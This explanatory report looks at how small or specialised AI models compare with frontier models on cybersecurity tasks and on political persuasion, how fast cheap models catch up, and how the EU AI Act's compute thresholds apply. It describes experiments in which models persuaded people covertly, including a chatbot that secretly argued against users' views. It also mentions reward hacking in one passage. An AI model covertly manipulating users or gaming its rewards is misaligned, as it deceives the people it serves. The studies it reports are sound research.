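Repeating the experiment on the newer models would show whether its result still holds. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey from August, says gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model its authors knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights and proposes also testing other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or editing its parameters directly.

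### Later specialists in cybersecurity

Small models have since done well at individual cybersecurity tasks. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters in Linux privilege escalation, which means gaining full control of a computer from an ordinary user's account. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's success rate, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3% on 12 scenarios kept out of training. The model outperformed every other one they tested that fits on a single consumer graphics card, and each success cost less than an eightieth as much as with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

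This is a much larger gain than OpenAI achieved, on a skill that attackers use. But the task is much narrower, with an automatic check and a limit of 20 rounds of interaction. The small model's low cost per success does not mean it succeeds as often as Claude. Privilege escalation is only one stage of an attack, since the attacker must first get into the computer. One of OpenAI's ranges combined privilege escalation with finding and using other people's accounts on a small network, and no model could complete that range unaided.

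Other small specialised models handle security analysis or defence. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by about 6 to 10 points on three tests of security analysis and slightly lowered its score on a test of security knowledge. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), researchers transferred a large model's method of defending simulated networks to a program several orders of magnitude smaller, with no noticeable drop in performance. A simulator has a limited set of situations and actions, so it is much easier to fit a complete strategy for it into a tiny model than to do the same for a real network.

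The security company Cantina started from a much larger model. In October 2026 it released apex-flash-1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to find vulnerabilities. Its base was GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with about 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion at a time. Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), an AI-written article that no human checked before publication, gives these results on 60 tasks kept out of the training:

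| Model | Tasks solved | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | $2.38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, before tuning | 36 | $4.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 High | 43 | $74.68 |

If these figures are right, Cantina's model comes close to Claude at about a thirtieth of the cost. The gain in ability from tuning is much less clear than this saving. The untuned model was already close to Claude, and tuning it added only four solved tasks. With 60 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the tasks are three versions each of 20 cases.

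Z.ai had itself trained the larger GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's tests GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires models to develop working attacks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

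The improvement did not appear in every test. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find one type of flaw, which lets users open other people's records. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 26.8% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how often its reports are correct. Semgrep warns that results vary from run to run, so the difference may be due to chance.

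Better post-training by a well-equipped developer can still make a large difference. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus at finding bugs, although it shares a base model with the weaker GLM-5. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because Iozzo compared two commercial releases, while OpenAI added narrow training to a finished model.

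The leading American developers can specialise their models too. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes. A cheap specialised model that matches a general frontier model may therefore still be well behind a frontier model with similar specialised training.

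## Training small models to persuade voters

A program cannot check whether an argument is persuasive, but researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they hear it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with tens of thousands of people in Britain and found that an open model with 8 billion parameters, combined with a second model that chose its replies, persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o. Persuasion is a better example than biology or cybersecurity of a small model catching up with a large one at a potentially harmful task, because OpenAI's further training of gpt-oss added little to its skills in those two fields.

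### Measuring persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They analysed 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant saw one of 707 political positions and answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. One position was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant then talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. The average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes. Afterwards the participant answered the same questions again.

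A control group had no persuasive conversation. In two of the experiments, its members instead chatted with a model about harmless topics such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. If the persuaded group averaged 60 and the control group 52, the effect would be 8 percentage points. Many people moving a little without crossing the midpoint could produce that effect, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

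The experiments varied several things at once, so Hackenburg and colleagues could compare their effects:

| Change | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten times more training compute, models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
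| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model choosing replies, closed models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training and instructions could matter more than a tenfold increase in compute. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, in which case OpenAI's changes to post-training explain why one was more persuasive than the other.

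The model was most persuasive when told to give people new facts and evidence. Telling it to listen to the participant's views first, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, education and party, helped only slightly, despite widespread fears about AI that personalises its arguments for each voter.

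### A large model choosing a small model's replies

A reward model predicts how well an answer will score. To build one for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each off at several points. They trained the reward model to predict from each partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end. In the second experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored all 12, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

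This procedure improves the replies without changing the model that writes them. If the 12 scores follow a normal distribution, the best is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The benefit therefore depends on how much the replies differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that closed models gained less because their replies were more alike.

These are the results from the second experiment, in March and April 2025. The compute figures for the GPT models are outside estimates.

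| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | 5.93 | 5.08 to 6.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reward model | 7.5 × 10^23, plus the reward model's | 8.97 | 8.06 to 9.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.64 | 6.93 to 8.35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with reward model | 3.8 × 10^25, plus the reward model's | 9.76 | 9.04 to 10.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8.38 | 7.16 to 9.60 |
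| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.55 | 7.30 to 9.79 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 11.44 | 10.09 to 12.78 |

The reward model made the small Llama 51% more persuasive, a gain of 3.04 points. Among models with identical post-training, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points, so the gain was worth about as much as

10^(3.04 / 1.83) ≈ 46

times more training compute. The uncertainty in the 1.83 figure alone gives a range of roughly 20 to 140 times. Heim and Koessler, when they defended compute thresholds, cited estimates of 5 to 20 times for post-training in general.

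The small Llama was trained with about 7% of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, while GPT-4o probably used well over that threshold. If the AI Act treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk, a small model matching GPT-4o is the kind of case that critics of compute thresholds have in mind.

But GPT-4o was a poor stand-in for frontier models. The version in this experiment was seven months old and no more persuasive than GPT-3.5, a much older model. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest large model, was about 2.5 points more persuasive than the small Llama with its reward model.

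The reward model was also a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote the replies, but a model above the EU threshold chose among them at every turn. Anyone running this system would need access to OpenAI's service, which OpenAI could withdraw. Fine-tuning the small model made little difference, and the method that worked relied on a large one. Hackenburg therefore overstated the result in the University of Oxford's announcement by saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". A smaller, open reward model might work too, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not try one.

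### Rewards that come from people

Choosing replies by their scores leaves the small model's parameters unchanged, so it is not reinforcement learning. But a developer could use the same reward model for reinforcement learning, and the finished model would no longer need GPT-4o to choose its replies. The risk is reward hacking, where the small model learns to write replies that score highly but do not persuade real people.

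The main difference between training a model to persuade and training it to do contest mathematics is how the developer gets the rewards. A program can check a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second. Scoring an attempt at persuasion requires a person to talk to the model for several minutes, and their rating may change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations took about 8,400 hours, or roughly £100,000 of participants' time at £12 an hour. By contrast, fine-tuning the small Llama on persuasive conversations needed at most about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or two hours on one H100 chip.

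Once somebody has collected such data, others could reuse it cheaply. But Hackenburg and colleagues have kept the raw conversations private to protect the participants, so anyone copying their work would have to collect new ones.

Some researchers avoid this cost by simulating the listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for a claim to a listener played by another language model. The reward was the rise in the listener's support for the claim. The small model improved substantially and also did better against listeners built on other models.

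Cheng and You asked 45 people to read conversations between two other models and judge the simulated listener's reactions, which the readers mostly found reasonable. The study did not test whether the trained model could persuade people, and these judgments are much weaker evidence than a change in a real person's opinion. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) name two main obstacles to this kind of training: realistic simulation, and working out which parts of a long conversation changed the listener's mind. Their method estimates the simulated listener's beliefs after every turn, so it can reward the persuader for each reply instead of only at the end of the conversation.

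### False claims can persuade too

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as the main way AI persuades, but it probably explains only part of the reward model's success. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained.

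The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy much more, from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points, but 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

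The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' belief that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

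A lack of knowledge is therefore less of a handicap in persuasion than in biology, where a wrong instruction can ruin a laboratory procedure. A wrong statistic can still persuade a voter who doesn't check it. The small Llama got about 30% of its claims wrong, and so did GPT-4.5, the most persuasive model in the second experiment.

The later study also suggests that much of AI's advantage comes from speed. Large frontier models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' pace, about 50 words per reply with a 90-second delay, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Small models can also write long replies quickly, although this study did not include them.

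### How long opinions stayed changed

In the first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. The model's effect had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 on one set of issues and from 8.99 to 3.75 on another, so about two-fifths of the effect remained. The researchers did not do this follow-up for the small Llama with its reward model.

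Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, five to ten months, and found that the effect of their AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders. A campaign would therefore need to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, or repeat them.

### Getting voters to talk

Participants in these experiments were paid, whereas a real campaign has to persuade people to start a conversation and stay in it. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported a test closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with features like those of ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular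 government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

After eight weeks, this hidden persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 points in the second.

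The hidden version failed partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added prompts that steered people towards economics. Among those who did encounter it, opinions moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

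This experiment simulated a company secretly changing a popular chatbot. A campaign with its own small model would have no existing users, so it would have to contact voters itself. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns tried AI text conversations before the November midterms, sometimes to persuade voters.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 2% of them complete a conversation. If support shifts by 21 percentage points among those 20,000 people, the campaign gains 4,200 supporters. If two-fifths of the effect remains a month later, it keeps about 1,700 of them, or 0.17% of the people it contacted. That could decide a very close election, but few others.

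Even this may be optimistic. The 21-point shift concerned a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and opinions of candidates are probably harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot would matter more to a campaign than making it a few points more persuasive, and a cheaper model does not increase that number.

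A campaign may not need a small model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 complied in every conversation when researchers asked them to argue for political positions in August 2025. A small open model would be most useful to someone who expects an AI company to close their account, such as the organiser of a covert foreign campaign.

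## Whether cheap models catch up with the frontier

Most of the small models described so far matched larger ones that were several months old, such as DeepSeek's R1 or the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If frontier models keep increasing their lead, cheap models will only match old ones, and a compute threshold will still identify the most capable models. But a high threshold will miss many models that are nearly as good if the gap closes. Researchers at MIT argued in 2025 that the gap will close, and a year later they worked out the conditions for this.

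### Diminishing returns to compute

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers who each start with $1,000 to train a model. One spends the same amount on a new model every year, producing the "meek" models of the title. The other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year, roughly the rate at which spending on the largest models grew between 2010 and 2022. Both benefit from better chips, which perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which achieve 2.8 times as much with each operation. Effective compute, which combines spending with these improvements, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second.

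The argument then relies on a scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is effective compute in FLOP. The constant 1.7 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Returns diminish because the exponent is small. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7.

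Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar initially pays for 10^17 operations, so both developers start with 10^20 FLOP. The formula then gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Loss on the fixed budget | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

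The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. By the tenth year the leader is spending 336,000 times as much, but its loss is so close to 1.7 that it can barely fall further. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent puts the widest point at about ten years, so the timing is much less certain than the eventual narrowing.

Under the same assumptions, a developer with a fixed budget needs 1.9 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. It reaches the leader's fifth-year loss only in year 9.7, and the leader's tenth-year loss in year 19. The delay grows even as the gap in loss shrinks, and a regulator who wants time to prepare may care more about the delay.

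People who only want to run a model should catch up sooner, provided someone else pays to train it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues present little real-world evidence. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best had come much closer to the overall leaders on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even seemed to widen. The data therefore offer stronger support for the claim about models that are cheap to run than for the claim about models that are cheap to train.

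Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning. The scaling law describes how well a model imitates human text, and there is a limit to how good an imitation can be, but reinforcement learning may teach a model skills that the text does not contain.

### Abilities without a ceiling

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) replied in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose five authors include all three from the original paper. They show that whether cheap models catch up with the frontier depends on how one measures ability.

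If a measure has an upper limit, as test accuracy does at 100%, the gap must eventually close as long as effective compute keeps growing for both developers. Both scores rise towards the same limit, and the leader's extra spending only gets it there sooner.

If a performance measure has no upper limit, the gap usually persists or widens. Suppose a score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute. If the leader triples its compute each year and the other developer's stays constant, the leader's advantage grows by about half a point a year indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures that grow smoothly without limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Log log C itself grows extremely slowly, rising only from 3.83 to 4.09 as C goes from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP.

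The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. If a task has n steps, the model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the task, then the longest task it can complete with success rate q is

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step task half the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes a 693-step task just as often. On a test of single steps, the two models would score 99% and 99.9%, and most people would call them equal.

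Now suppose both models become ten times less likely to make a mistake. Their test scores rise to 99.9% and 99.99%, so the difference falls from 0.9 points to 0.09. But the tasks they can complete lengthen to 693 and 6,931 steps, so the difference grows from 624 steps to 6,238. If each step takes a person one minute, the weaker model can do a long day's work and the stronger one nearly three weeks' work.

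Real models sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so the formula probably overstates the effect of small errors. It also predicts slower progress than has occurred. Under the scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much effective compute, which would take the leader about 22 months at the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, but the evaluator METR found that task length doubled about every seven months. Better post-training and tools probably explain much of the difference, and other developers can copy those more cheaply than a large pre-training run.

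Fogelson and colleagues also apply METR's trend directly. They assume that the two developers were level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that a fixed budget has since allowed progress at 55% of the leader's speed. The constants in their code give these figures:

| Date | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget | Success on a four-hour task, leader | Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget |
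|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 8 hours | 1.1 hours | 64% | 25% |
| Start of 2030 | 318 hours | 8.3 hours | 98% | 65% |
| Start of 2035 | 121,000 hours | 217 hours | 99.99% | 97% |

These figures are illustrative, and few people would confidently predict that a seven-month doubling time will last until 2035. But they show how the gap on four-hour tasks can fall from 39 points to 3 while the gap in task length becomes enormous.

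Whether a dangerous ability has a ceiling depends on what causes the harm. Chess programs can keep improving against one another, but a cheap smartphone can already beat every human player, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program. Similarly, for some kinds of misuse, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may matter little, and cheap models will eventually reach that level too. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, or on whether the attacker's model is better than the defender's, in which case even a small lead can remain valuable.

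### How far behind open models are

Most measurements of the lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry's estimate of six to seven months comes from Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reached a similar estimate in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

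The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks and in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro equalled Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never been at the frontier in cybersecurity.

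Small differences in reliability that build up over many steps would produce this pattern. However, AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also warns that the lag may not stay this short, because two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances in cybersecurity it had seen. Kimi K3 did not achieve any full exploits, which suggests that open models had not yet matched those advances by the summer.

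Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they could complete, and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The task length of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks 2^(4.4 / 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the lag stayed at 4.4 months, this ratio would stay the same, but the difference in hours would keep doubling. However, the task length of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though a trend fitted to a handful of recent models could easily change.

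According to Epoch AI's latest figure, from August 2025, models small enough to run at home were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI considered models that fit on one high-end gaming card, the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The card can hold a model with up to 40 billion parameters if they are compressed to about four bits each.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
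| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, task length | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models for one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

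The lag for home hardware was about seven months on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but over twelve on LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. The longer lag on LM Arena fits Epoch AI's warning that the lag may be longer in ordinary use than on benchmarks, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

None of these figures directly tests the meek-models argument, because open-model developers don't have fixed budgets. They train larger models each year, and some have trained them on closed models' outputs. Even a model that runs on a gaming card may have been expensive to train. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

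The figures are also for general models, and a model fine-tuned for a narrow task can be ahead of the trend on that task. In mathematics contests, for example, VibeThinker-3B came close to models that were then about six months old, with less than a tenth of the parameters in the limit Epoch AI set for a gaming card.

### The falling cost of a given ability

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about five- to tenfold a year. These are prices for using models, and they fall partly because of competition and cheaper chips. A training-compute threshold is measured in operations, so neither of those affects it. Better algorithms do matter for the threshold, and the MIT papers assume that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year.

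At that rate, if an ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, a developer can reproduce it below a threshold T after

years = ln(C / T) / ln(2.8)

Models trained below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP take 2.2 years to gain an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP, but only eight months to gain one that first appears at 2 × 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore gives the most warning about abilities that need far more compute than the threshold when they first appear.

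The 2.8-fold rate may overstate how fast small models improve. Fogelson and colleagues point to research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, and leading companies also keep some improvements secret. Both would make cheap models take longer to catch up.

Cheap specialisation shortens the delay in catching up with the frontier. Heim and Koessler cited a range of gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more compute. If a narrow fine-tune gained that much on a dangerous task, and the frontier model had no similar training, the delay would shrink by 1.6 to 2.9 years. An ability that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP could then be available below the EU's threshold within eight months at the low end of the range, or immediately at the high end. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is a reason to doubt that the gain would be so large in biology.

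### Using the delay

Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period when only large developers have an ability. During this period, regulators have only a few companies to deal with, and those companies can learn how the ability might cause harm before it spreads. They also warn that a small group can use the same period to gain power over everyone else.

In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can be useful if defenders have access to the best closed models. They can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. But they also need to get the fixes to users quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Mozilla had not yet sent them to users. A software maker that takes weeks to distribute a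 fix can therefore lose much of the time it gained by having a better model.

A training-compute threshold can trigger tests that reveal a dangerous ability, but if nobody prepares for that ability to spread, the threshold only postpones the harm. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, as some proposals recommend, would prolong the delay but also bring many more developers under the rules.

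For abilities without a ceiling, identifying the leading models remains useful even after cheap ones improve. A cheap model in 2030 may be able to do everything the best model of 2026 could do, while the best model of 2030 can carry out far longer attacks. Regulators would then have to watch the leading model for new dangers while defenders dealt with the older attacks, which anyone with a gaming graphics card could by then carry out.

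## The EU AI Act's thresholds and its one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products that use them. The model rules apply only if a model is general-purpose and has a provider, normally the company that developed it and offers it in Europe. The provider has stricter duties if the model also poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials use training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, who its provider is, and whether it poses systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

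### General-purpose models

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks, so it chose an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission based the 10^23 figure on eight unnamed models with roughly one to four billion parameters, most of which took between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It first suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its earlier examples were unrepresentative, since universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. One of the eight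 remaining models has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the same figures used earlier to estimate the training compute of VibeThinker-1.5B's base model.

Compute does not settle the matter. The guidelines describe several models that took 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and still fall outside the rules because they do only one kind of thing:

- transcribing speech, or reading text aloud
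- sharpening images or filling in their missing parts
- playing chess or video games
- modelling the weather
- generating music or sound effects

The opposite can also happen, if a model below 10^23 FLOP turns out to be unusually versatile.

VibeThinker-1.5B is a borderline case. It writes text, and its known compute is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but its developers recommend it only for contest-style mathematics and coding. It can still attempt a science question or a conversation, even if badly, which makes it much more versatile than a speech transcriber. Most fine-tuned language models keep some of their base model's breadth, so few would avoid being classed as general-purpose as easily as a chess program.

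The exemption makes sense for a weather model, but it would be harder to defend for a model that could only break into computers. Such a model would fall outside the Act's rules on models however good it became. The Act leaves narrow tools mainly to its rules on AI products, which depend on how people use them. Some of these rules, including a ban on certain manipulative systems, are already in force. Those for "high-risk" uses will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

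The provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk mainly has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it does not have to supply the documentation. None of these duties requires the provider to test the model for dangerous abilities.

### Systemic risk

Those tests become compulsory when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training has finished. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and it cannot gain an exemption by citing its safeguards.

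High-impact capabilities are judged against the best current models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A small model that matches last year's frontier model may not have high-impact capabilities now.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the main systemic risks. In the last of these areas, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with help from a reward model, was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

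The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If cheap models can manipulate voters as well as the most advanced ones can, a company could argue that the danger is no longer specific to the most advanced models. The spread of a dangerous ability might therefore weaken the legal case for treating it as a systemic risk, though the Commission would probably oppose that interpretation.

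### Which operations count

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For models without systemic risk, it counts the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has crossed 10^25 operations, it also counts other work that improved the model, such as generating synthetic training data.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
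|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes |
| Training the models whose parameters the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluating the model, or running experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

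The compute used to generate discarded data counts as well. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, it has to include the compute for all 100. This adds little to a small distilled model's total. R1 used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate the samples for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. If DeepSeek had discarded nine samples for each one it kept, the figure would have been 3 × 10^21, still less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the base model.

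Reinforcement learning is less clear-cut because the model generates its own training data, a case the guidelines' annex on counting does not mention. The compute used to generate the model's answers almost certainly counts towards the 10^25 threshold, since it contributes to the model's abilities. Under the narrower definition, a company could argue that only the training updates count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so if the developer trained on every answer, leaving out generation would reduce the reinforcement learning total by about a quarter.

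Developers may use any reasonable method of estimation, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

### A third of the original compute

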